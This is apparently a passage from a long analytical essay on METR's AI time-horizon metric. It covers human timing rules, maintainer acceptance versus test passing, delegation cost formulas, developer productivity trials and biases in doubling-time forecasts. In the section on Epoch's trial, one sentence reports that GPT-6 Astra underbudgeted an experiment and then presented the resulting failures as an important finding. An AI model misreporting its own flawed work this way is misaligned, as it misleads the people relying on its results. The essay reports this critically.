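But two defensible changes to the comparison remove most of a sixfold gap, even though the model did nothing differently. METR could make a better comparison with data it already has, because it asked the maintainers how long they would need to write a proper patch from scratch.

A patch that is missing a paragraph of documentation scores zero, the same as a patch that solves the wrong problem, even though someone could fix the documentation in minutes. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR says it isn't claiming that the models are incapable of passing review, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems.

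This objection is only partly right, because many of the rejected patches evidently needed more than one small correction to be accepted. METR also asked the maintainers to rate how much progress each patch made towards something they could merge, and counted a patch as a success if it was rated above 80% and had passed the tests. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the models' success rates were still only about half their rates on the tests alone.

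The horizon for acceptable work is therefore probably shorter than the horizon for work that passes tests, but by less than the table suggests.

### Writing the maintainers' judgment down

The coding company Cognition has tried to score acceptance automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards into written criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution gets a weighted score based on which of the other criteria it meets.

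Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of these test thoroughness. For example, the instructions may mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a closely related part, and a good solution fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at launch and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

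These scores do not measure the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes every blocker can still score less than 100%. The share of solutions that pass every blocker must therefore be at least as high as the average score, so Opus 5.5 passed every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

Every model that Cognition compared scored 9 to 27 points lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. Version 2.0 had stricter criteria and its reference solutions changed 89% more lines of code, so its tasks would surely have taken people longer. Without human times for both versions, we can't tell whether a model's time horizon would be shorter on version 2.0. The 40 hours per task can't be used as human times, because they measure the work of writing the task and its criteria.

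FrontierCode also shows that accepted work can have flaws. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, and Cognition's audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in it. A clock that stopped at acceptance would have counted that code as finished. The benchmark's standard may therefore be higher than the one human contributors had to meet in practice.

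### Work that has no tests

Much office work has no equivalent of a test suite, so the earliest sensible end is when someone accepts the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders applied the same standards as for employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

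Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the results if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. That experiment has to be run again, whereas Fable 5.1's cluttered chart might have needed only a round of comments.

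Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

This result doesn't show that the time horizon is close to zero, because "rejected or revised" is a demanding test for a first draft, and many employees' first drafts would fail it. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing it makes sense for a list of work that AI can't yet do, but a time horizon measurement has to include the tasks that models complete successfully as well. If each task is removed as soon as models can do it, the success rate on the remaining tasks will stay low however much the models improve.

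The AI-designed evaluations in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. METR's staff judged them as the people who would have to accept the work, but a result of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals they would also have rejected. The task of scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America describes it, includes a human comparison. Neither result comes with a number of hours, so neither can be used to extend the time horizon to this kind of work.

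### Why METR still relies on automatic scores

The main reason to let a program decide when work is finished is to save reviewers' time. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, and six runs of each make 1,368 results per model. If a qualified person spent half an hour on each result, reviewing one model would take 684 hours, or about four working months. A program can score the same results quickly, and METR can reuse it for the next model with almost no extra work.

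Automatic scoring also normally gives the same code the same result, whereas METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. This was partly because the maintainers lacked their projects' usual testing tools and partly because reviewers disagree.

For a chart that covers several years, the most important advantage is that the standard doesn't change. METR points out that as AI agents write and review more of the code, maintainers may change what they accept. If reviewers became more lenient, horizons would grow even if the models didn't improve.

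A fixed standard can still be a bad one. OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change can be so strict that they reject other valid solutions. METR's 2026 study found this in only 1 of 27 issues, too few to offset the many patches that passed the tests but failed review. A fixed standard can also become a worse guide over time. METR suspects that training models with rewards from automatic checks makes them better at work a program can check than at other work. If so, the same test score would represent different amounts of usable work in different years.

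## Checking and rework after the first submission

Someone who hands a task to an AI agent has to explain what they want, check what comes back and fix whatever is wrong with it. A time horizon includes none of this time. METR also stops timing people when they submit their work, whereas an employee might spend another hour the next day responding to a reviewer's comments.

An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks therefore doesn't necessarily save half an hour per task.

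### The expected cost of delegating

Suppose a person needs T minutes to do a task alone. They can instead spend s minutes briefing an agent and r minutes reviewing its work. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person discards the result and starts from scratch. The expected human time is

s + r + (1 − p)T.

With s = 5, r = 10, T = 60 and p = 0.5, this is 5 + 10 + 30 = 45 minutes, so delegating saves 15 minutes on average. It saves time only if

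p > (s + r) / T,

which is 0.25 here. The agent's own running time doesn't appear in the formula, because the person can do something else while the agent works.

In this formula, p is the chance that the work is good enough to use. If the agent's 50% success rate referred to passing tests, and maintainers would merge only about half of the work that passed, as in METR's 2026 study, p would be 0.25 and the saving would disappear.

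Using the simplified curve p = h / (h + T), the time saved is

hT / (h + T) − (s + r).

The table shows the results for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Task time | Agent's success rate | Expected human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 75% | 20 minutes | none |
| 1 hour | 50% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes (25%) |
| 2 hours | 33% | 1 hour 35 minutes | 25 minutes (21%) |
| 8 hours | 11% | 7 hours 22 minutes | 38 minutes (8%) |

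The 20-minute task isn't worth delegating even though the agent succeeds three times out of four. On very long tasks, the saving approaches but never exceeds 45 minutes. Even that estimate is too high, because nobody can explain an eight-hour project in five minutes and check it in ten. METR's maintainers needed only 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, but the solutions were small fixes to code they knew.

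If the agent's horizon doubles to two hours, its success rate on the one-hour task rises to 67% and the expected human time falls from 45 to 35 minutes, so the person gets through such tasks only 1.3 times as fast. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa gives another reason that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer.

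### What a failure costs

Starting from scratch is only one way to deal with a failure. If repairing the agent's work takes a fraction f of the original task time, the expected human time is

s + r + (1 − p)fT.

For the one-hour task with a 50% success rate, f makes a large difference:

- If f is one third, the share METR estimated for bringing test-passing code up to a project's standard, the total is 25 minutes.
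- If f is 1, it is 45 minutes, as before.
- If f is 1.5, because the person spends half an hour trying to rescue the agent's code before starting over, it is 60 minutes and delegating saves nothing.

The person could also ask the agent to try again. Suppose a second attempt needs no new briefing, only another ten minutes of review. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the expected time is

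5 + 10 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.5 × 60) = 35 minutes.

But if the agent always succeeds on half of these tasks and never on the other half, the second attempt never helps and the expected time is 50 minutes. Both agents have the same 50% horizon. METR found GPT-5 to be a mixture of the two, so its expected time would fall in between.

The human work in these examples ranges from 25 to 60 minutes, even though they all use the same one-hour task and 50% success rate. A 50% horizon alone can't predict time saved because it doesn't measure how the agent fails or how easily someone can fix the result.

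### Faults that the reviewer misses

The formulas so far assume that the reviewer notices every failure. Suppose the reviewer misses a share m of them, and each missed fault later costs D minutes. If the person redoes the rest from scratch, the expected time becomes

s + r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)T + mD].

If the reviewer misses 20% of failures and each missed failure adds three hours, the total is 57 minutes, which removes nearly all of the time saved. If each one adds more than three and a half hours, delegating takes longer than doing the task alone. More careful review would reduce m but increase r.

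When nobody can check the work, r is zero and m is 1. If a fault takes 50 hours to fix, delegating the one-hour task is worthwhile only if p is above 98.2%. Kwa similarly writes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. We can't tell from METR's data how long such tasks can be. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than the whole TH1.1 suite contains.

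People's work is often reviewed too. If a colleague spends ten minutes checking whatever a person submits, doing the one-hour task without AI takes 70 minutes of human time. Delegating it takes 5 + 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 50 minutes, so the saving rises from 15 to 20 minutes. Comparing reviewed AI work with a human time that stops at submission therefore understates the time saved by delegating.

### A trial that timed the rework

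In its 2025 trial of AI tools, METR used a later end point than in its time horizon work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They reported the time they spent both before submitting a pull request and afterwards, making the changes a reviewer had asked for.

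Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But the trial measured some quantities that are only assumed in the simple model. Screen recordings showed developers spending 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or about 11 minutes and 5 minutes of a two-hour task. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs.

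For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of roughly an hour, the simple model would have predicted a speedup, with a two-hour task taking 95 minutes. A 19% slowdown means the task would take about 143 minutes, more than the 135 minutes the formula gives for an agent that always fails. But the formula fits this trial only loosely, because developers could use AI for parts of a task instead of delegating all of it. The lower end of the slowdown's confidence interval also corresponds to only 122 minutes, which is below 135.

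Still, the result suggests that failed attempts to use AI sometimes took longer than starting over. The developers' familiarity with their projects probably contributed too, since AI slowed them down more on issues they knew well. METR's one-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take outsiders, so a task that took one of these insiders an hour was probably beyond it.

Developers spent about as much time after review with AI as without it, so stopping the clock at submission would have given a similar result. The trial did not measure the reviewers' own time. It also can't show how rework grows with task length, because Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of at most two hours and had developers split longer ones.

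### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. By then, many developers were reluctant to do half their tasks without AI. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

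Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers declined to take part, possibly in part because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some didn't finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. As with failed baselines, the missing times are probably not random.

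*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favored a high speedup. Its author doesn't present this as a best guess, and the estimate depends on assumptions about tasks that nobody timed.

Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and gives each 20 minutes of attention, each task takes an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's work. If the developer reports an hour for each task, the data will include three hours of work when the developer worked for one. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the same task had a different end point depending on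 whether they could use AI.

AI also changes which tasks people choose. METR distinguishes between the speedup on the tasks people did before, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. For example, a developer may build a dashboard in one hour with AI after never building it because it would have taken ten. That is a tenfold speedup on a new task, but the dashboard is probably worth less than ten hours of their time, or they would have built it earlier.

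In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported increase in the value of work from using AI was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. METR doubts that the effect is this large, and developers in the 2025 trial had been wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

### Eight hours on a fixed task

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from choosing tasks that suit AI. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

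Counting active time solves much of the problem with parallel agents, and it includes the human effort of instructing the AI and dealing with its mistakes. But the pilot covers only one task, whose end point is unusually easy to check because a program can measure how fast a script runs. No colleague had to accept the code. The pilot also compares two AI models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working alone.

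Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about 2.2-fold over that period. That is similar to the 1.8-fold speedup, but the two numbers need not match. In the one-hour example, doubling the horizon made the person only 1.3 times as fast.

A natural experiment found no clear benefit from using a better model on everyday work. In June 2026, a US export control directive suspended access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most developers who had been using it switched to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Five ordinary model upgrades didn't raise the share.

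More than 90% of the pull requests were merged whichever model the developers used, so there was little room for improvement. The formula also gives only a small gain. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.98 on the one-hour task, the expected human time falls from 18 to about 16 minutes, and most of that time is briefing and review. Hua suspects that developers mainly give agents work that the older model could already do.

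Developers didn't merge significantly more pull requests per week after upgrades, but they might have spent less time on each. The study didn't measure working hours, so it could have missed such savings. A merge is also weak evidence of quality, because developers merged their own work in 95% of the sampled pull requests.

### More pull requests, less human review

In a company, AI can save an author time but add to a colleague's review time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Ten months later, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

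The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. As automated reviewers took over much of the work, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

In the formula, this reduces the human r per change but may increase m. The evidence on m is mildly reassuring. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, and authors didn't follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

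A pull request is also a poor unit of work because it has no fixed size. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But longer code doesn't necessarily accomplish more, and the study doesn't measure how long each change would have taken a person without AI.

### From commits to releases

The measured benefit of AI also shrinks as the end point moves closer to the user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

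| Measure of output | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased but their total use in the first three months didn't.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, the corresponding production function is

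Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code coming in, H is human effort at the next stage and Y is that stage's output. Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% unless people put in more effort or the stage itself changed.

The study doesn't show that most of the time saved in writing code is lost later, because it counts output, not hours. A release can contain any number of changes, so a team that put twice as many changes into the same number of releases would show no increase. The GitHub and marketplace data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

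### Difficulty and time saved

METR can reply that a time horizon is meant to measure difficulty, not productivity. Joel Becker, who worked on both the time horizon paper and the 2025 trial, describes the metric this way in a talk summarized by the conference series AI Engineer.

The reply is convincing as a defense of leaving s and r out of the metric. Both depend on the user and their tools as well as on the model. If METR included them, better software for reviewing code could lengthen a model's horizon even though the model hadn't changed.

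But anyone who uses time horizons to forecast how much AI will speed up research must get this information elsewhere. Kwa says that converting a time horizon into a speedup requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand when they do a task of a given length with an AI of a given horizon. Screen recordings or detailed logs could provide this. METR has also analyzed transcripts of 5,305 Claude Code sessions from its technical staff to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains.

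The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a task takes without AI, then timing a person doing it with the latest agent. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours without AI. It suggests that 50 tasks averaging one hour with AI would cost about $10,000 per model. The measured time would include briefing the agent and checking and repairing its work, but the speedup would depend on the estimate for unaided work. If someone finished the interpreter in four hours with AI, the speedup would be 20-fold using the 80-hour estimate, but 10-fold if the estimate were 40 hours.

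## Which boundary choices change the trend and which only shift it

A timing rule that is wrong by the same factor for every task still gives the right growth rate. Few of the choices described so far affect all tasks equally. Counting reading time lengthens short tasks the most, and dropping failed attempts shortens long ones the most.

### Errors that grow with the task

A power law is the simplest description of an error that changes with task length. Suppose one timing rule gives a task time t and another gives

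m = c × t^a.

If a is 1, the two rules differ by the constant factor c. If a is greater than 1, the second rule stretches long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, and if a is less than 1, by a smaller factor.

If an agent has horizon h under the first rule, its horizon under the second is H = c × h^a. When h doubles, H grows by a factor of 2^a. So if h doubles every D months, H doubles every D/a months. The constant c affects only the level.

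The agents' results can't show which rule METR is using. Because log H − log m = a(log h − log t), the success curve has the same value under both rules:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = σ((β/a)(log H − log m)).

The second version has a different slope, β/a, but it predicts the same success rate on every task. Telling the two versions apart therefore requires better information about the human times, not more runs, more models or better statistics.

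Suppose outsiders take twice as long as insiders on tasks that take an insider one hour, and ten times as long on tasks that take an insider 100 hours. Then c is 2 and 2 × 100^a = 1,000, so a = log 500 / log 100, or about 1.35. A doubling time of 3.6 months in outsiders' hours would be 3.6 × 1.35 = 4.9 months in insiders' hours. If outsiders instead take ten times as long on the one-hour tasks and twice as long on the 100-hour tasks, a is about 0.65 and the horizon doubles every 2.3 months in insiders' hours.

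Nobody has timed both groups on 100-hour tasks, so both cases are illustrations. The little evidence available favors a slowdown that shrinks as tasks get longer. METR's contractors took about 80 minutes on fixes that took maintainers 5 minutes, and 113 minutes on one that took 20, which gives an exponent of only 0.25. The exponent can't stay that low on much longer tasks, because contractors would then be faster than maintainers on anything that took the maintainers more than about 3.3 hours. An exponent measured over one range of task lengths is therefore weak evidence about the next range.

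### How far an error moves a forecast

A constant error of factor c moves a forecast by log₂ c doublings. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is about 23 months at a seven-month doubling time and 12 months at a 3.6-month doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues compared the effects of an error in the horizon and an error in the doubling time, using o1, whose 39-minute horizon was eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long. They conclude that long-range forecasts depend much more on the growth rate than on constant factors.

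That conclusion is weaker now that horizons are longer. A working month is about two doublings from a working week, or 7.4 months at the current pace. Doubling the doubling time would add another 7.4 months, and so would a constant 4.2-fold error. The smallest slowdown METR measured for its contractors was more than 4.2-fold. For predicting when AI will do a month of an insider's work, a constant error may now matter as much as the growth rate.

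Neither error affects a forecast that uses only insiders' hours or only outsiders' hours throughout. In the first example, the horizon is 40 hours in outsiders' time, and the target project takes an insider 100 hours. The same project takes an outsider 1,000 hours, so the horizon has to grow 25-fold, which takes 16.7 months. Doing the whole calculation in insiders' hours gives the same date. Comparing the 40 hours directly with the 100 mistakenly gives less than five months.

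Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives an example of a large level shift. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so an 80% horizon could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen one. In Moss's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 21.1 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, a 26-fold difference. At Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, that difference should delay any milestone by about 20 months. Moss's forecasts under steady exponential growth match this. The date for an 80% horizon of one month moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030, and so does the date for a horizon of 125 years.

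Changing the assumed shape of growth, by contrast, matters more the further away the target is. If growth accelerates instead of staying exponential, a 50% horizon of one month arrives 10 months sooner, and one of 125 years arrives 31 months sooner. Moss found that METR's data fit both shapes about equally well.

The size of the 80% gap is in dispute. Moss found 80% horizons far shorter than METR's, but a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had produced horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results likely differed because Moss had treated estimated task times like measured ones, so errors in the estimates looked like real differences in difficulty.

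### A clock that changes partway

Some choices affect only part of the scale. Suppose METR rates every task above eight hours at twice its true length and rates shorter tasks correctly. If the true horizon grows from 4 to 16 hours, it doubles twice, but the measured horizon grows from 4 to 32 hours and doubles three times. With a true doubling time of 3.6 months, the measured doubling time would be 2.4 months over that period. Afterwards the measured growth rate would be correct again, but every measured horizon would still be twice its true length.

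One extra doubling hardly affects the long-run trend. The increase from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 40 hours is about 16 doublings, so adding a seventeenth makes growth look 6% faster. Over the most recent year, which contains only three or four doublings, the same error would look like a marked acceleration.

Eight hours is a plausible place for such a break. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. For longer tasks, METR relies mostly on estimates. The leading models passed eight hours at about the same time. Cotra gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out 2.5 months later. That is a doubling every two months. A change in how task length is measured could produce part of a jump like that.

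METR tested one version of this explanation in its March 2026 note on modeling assumptions by recalculating the horizons with every task's rated length capped at eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%, and older models' by less. Even a 15% cut leaves Opus 4.6 at about 10 hours, twice the figure for Opus 4.5, so overrated long tasks explain little of the jump. The test doesn't cover long tasks whose rated lengths are too short, or overrated tasks below the cap, such as a two-hour task rated at six.

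### What moves when the analysis changes

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues randomly perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of noise and recalculated when AI would reach a one-month horizon. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, varied the weights and the regularization, and multiplied every task time by a random factor drawn from the spread of their baseline times. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They found that a doubling time much longer than eight months was unlikely.

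METR trusted the growth rate more than any single horizon because errors tend to affect all the models together. If the suite's tasks are easy for their length, for example, every model's horizon goes up. METR found a similar pattern after scoring tasks for "messiness", using 16 properties such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance rose at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves. The move to TH1.1 left the long-run growth rate since 2019 almost unchanged, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131. METR reports that individual horizons shifted somewhat, mostly within the earlier confidence intervals.

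Errors affect models unequally when one model is close to the top of the suite. In METR's March 2026 note, several reasonable changes shortened the horizon of Opus 4.6, then the leading model, but had much less effect on older models.

| Change to the calculation | Opus 4.6 (12 hours before the change) | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | No substantial reduction |
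| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes | Mostly within 5–10% |
| Correct for random error in task times | 7 hours 38 minutes | Little change before Opus 4.5 |

In the top row, better results on short tasks surprisingly give the model a shorter horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make METR's curve shallow, so it crosses 50% at tasks much longer than those the model mostly solves. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the 50% point to shorter tasks.

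Changes like these affect the recent trend. Correcting for random error reduces the newest horizon by 36%, or 0.64 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If the correction removes 0.64 doublings at the end of that year and none at the start, the doubling time lengthens to 4.5 months. METR stresses that this correction is very uncertain, and that the reduction for frontier models could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

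ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which allowed for errors in the human times, made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is about 11 days at the current pace.

The horizon levels were much less stable. The spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A systematic error that large would equal 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Even if the 28% applied to the oldest models and the 47% to the newest, the difference would add only 0.2 doublings to the whole trend.

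That result applies to treating failures as missing information about task times. Using failures to set the standard changes the trend far more. With the human-relative measure that *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defends, the doubling time was 1.9 months instead of 6.8.

SWE-bench Verified also gave a different growth rate, with a doubling time of 70 days compared with 143 on METR's own tasks. If the difference comes entirely from how people were timed, it corresponds to an exponent of about 2. The 10% limit on the change therefore holds for the variations ErnestScribbler tried, but other reasonable ways of timing people might exceed it.

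### Stronger people on harder tasks

ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. This bias could change the doubling time, and the available data can't test for it. METR could have assigned the tasks that way, or weaker baseliners could have avoided the hard tasks or failed them, which would exclude their times because METR averages only successful attempts.

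Suppose tasks that take a typical person 6 minutes were timed with people of typical speed, but tasks that take a typical person 10 hours were timed with people twice as fast. The measured times would then span a factor of 50 instead of 100, so measured time would scale roughly as typical time to the power 0.85. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would be about 3.1 months if the same kind of person had timed every task, so the measured trend would understate the rate of progress.

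Testing this requires knowing who did which task. If the same people did both short and long tasks, a statistical model could separate each person's speed from each task's length. According to Moss, the public data contain only the average time of successful attempts at each task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed for the test.

### Why random noise is no substitute for bias

Kwa and colleagues included errors in task times in their sensitivity analysis, and the forecast hardly changed. But they drew a separate random factor for each task, and independent errors like these mostly cancel out.

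METR later measured the size of individual errors. About 80% of single baseline attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true task time, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. The standard deviation for a single attempt is 0.78 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.2.

Suppose a suite has 20 one-hour tasks and 20 hundred-hour tasks, and each task has one baseline with an independent error of that size. The average error within each group has a standard deviation of 0.78/√20 = 0.17. The error in the ratio between the groups has a standard deviation of 0.78 × √(2/20) = 0.25, so the measured ratio will typically be off by about 28%.

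In the example with insiders and outsiders, the gap was off by a factor of 5. That is 1.61 in natural log units, more than six standard deviations, so 10,000 random draws would almost certainly not include a case like it. Perturbing each task independently will give a stable growth rate whether or not such a bias exists.

A shared assumption is enough to cause such a bias. If everyone who estimates a long task pictures an expert who already knows the codebase, all the estimates will be too short by a similar factor, and averaging more of them won't remove the error. If the contractors are all new to the code, the times will be too long instead.

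Random errors also tend to exaggerate the longest ratings. The suite contains fewer 40-hour tasks than 10-hour tasks, so a task rated at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task rated too high than a longer one rated too low. The exaggerated ratings lengthen the horizons of the models that solve those tasks.

To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the task times and measured how the horizons changed. It then extrapolated back to zero noise, which gave 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. This method corrects for scatter around the true times, but not for an error that shifts all the long ratings by the same factor.

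### When human time stops predicting difficulty

Even if human time were measured perfectly, equal ratios of it might not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve that was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their models predicted better than METR's kind of curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

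The reading time at the start of short tasks doesn't explain the flat stretch. With a fixed overhead of 5 minutes, tasks with 1 and 5 minutes of work would be recorded as 6 and 10 minutes. A fivefold difference in work would appear as less than a twofold difference in recorded time, so difficulty would rise steeply with recorded time instead of staying flat. Overhead that varies a lot from task to task could help produce a flat stretch, because recorded times would then reflect the work involved less accurately. METR's recordings suggest that overhead does vary, but nobody has tested whether it varies enough. Nguyen and Fithian don't look for a cause in the timing, because they assume for their analysis that the human times are sound.

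They also gave each AI system an ability score based mainly on which tasks it solved. Once rescaled, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. This is good evidence that METR's straight-line assumption didn't create the trend. The match can't confirm the doubling time in hours, though, because the rescaling has two free constants. These constants multiply the score and shift it on a logarithmic scale, as a and c do in the power law. If such a law distorted every human time, the match would be just as good.

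The relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the existing line, and their data stop at about 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues have since added tasks that are meant to take people far longer. If difficulty is nearly flat between one day and one week, models could progress quickly from day-long to week-long tasks with only a modest gain in ability.

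Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Saying that capability grows exponentially requires a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. This objection is strong against the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every few months. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that the time people need for the tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. Hours are equal units, so the main problem for that claim is the timing rules.

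### The choices side by side

The table compares METR's choices with their main alternatives. "Too fast" means the measured doubling time is shorter than it would be under the alternative.

| Choice | Effect on level | Likely effect on growth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for machines | Lengthens some machine learning tasks | Too fast, if long tasks involve more waiting | Conjecture |
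| Counting reading and submission | Adds minutes to each task | Too slow up to about an hour, then negligible | Share of time measured in 50 recordings; fixed size assumed |
| Timing tasks of a few seconds separately | Leaves out setup on the shortest tasks | Too fast from seconds to minutes, then too slow | Rules known; size conjectured |
| Counting time spent recalling professional knowledge | Lengthens tasks by a third or more | None, if the share is the same at all lengths | Share measured; constancy assumed |
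| Timing outsiders | 5 to 18 times as long on short fixes | Too slow if the factor shrinks with length, too fast if it grows | Measured on four fixes; conjecture for long tasks |
| Using stronger people for harder tasks | Shortens hard tasks | Too slow | Conjecture; needs unpublished data |
| Dropping failed attempts | Counting them raises horizons by 28–47% | Probably too slow, by less than 10% | Reanalysis of METR's data |
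| Estimating most times above 8 hours | Unknown direction | One-off jump or dip near 8 hours | Individual errors measured; shared error unknown |
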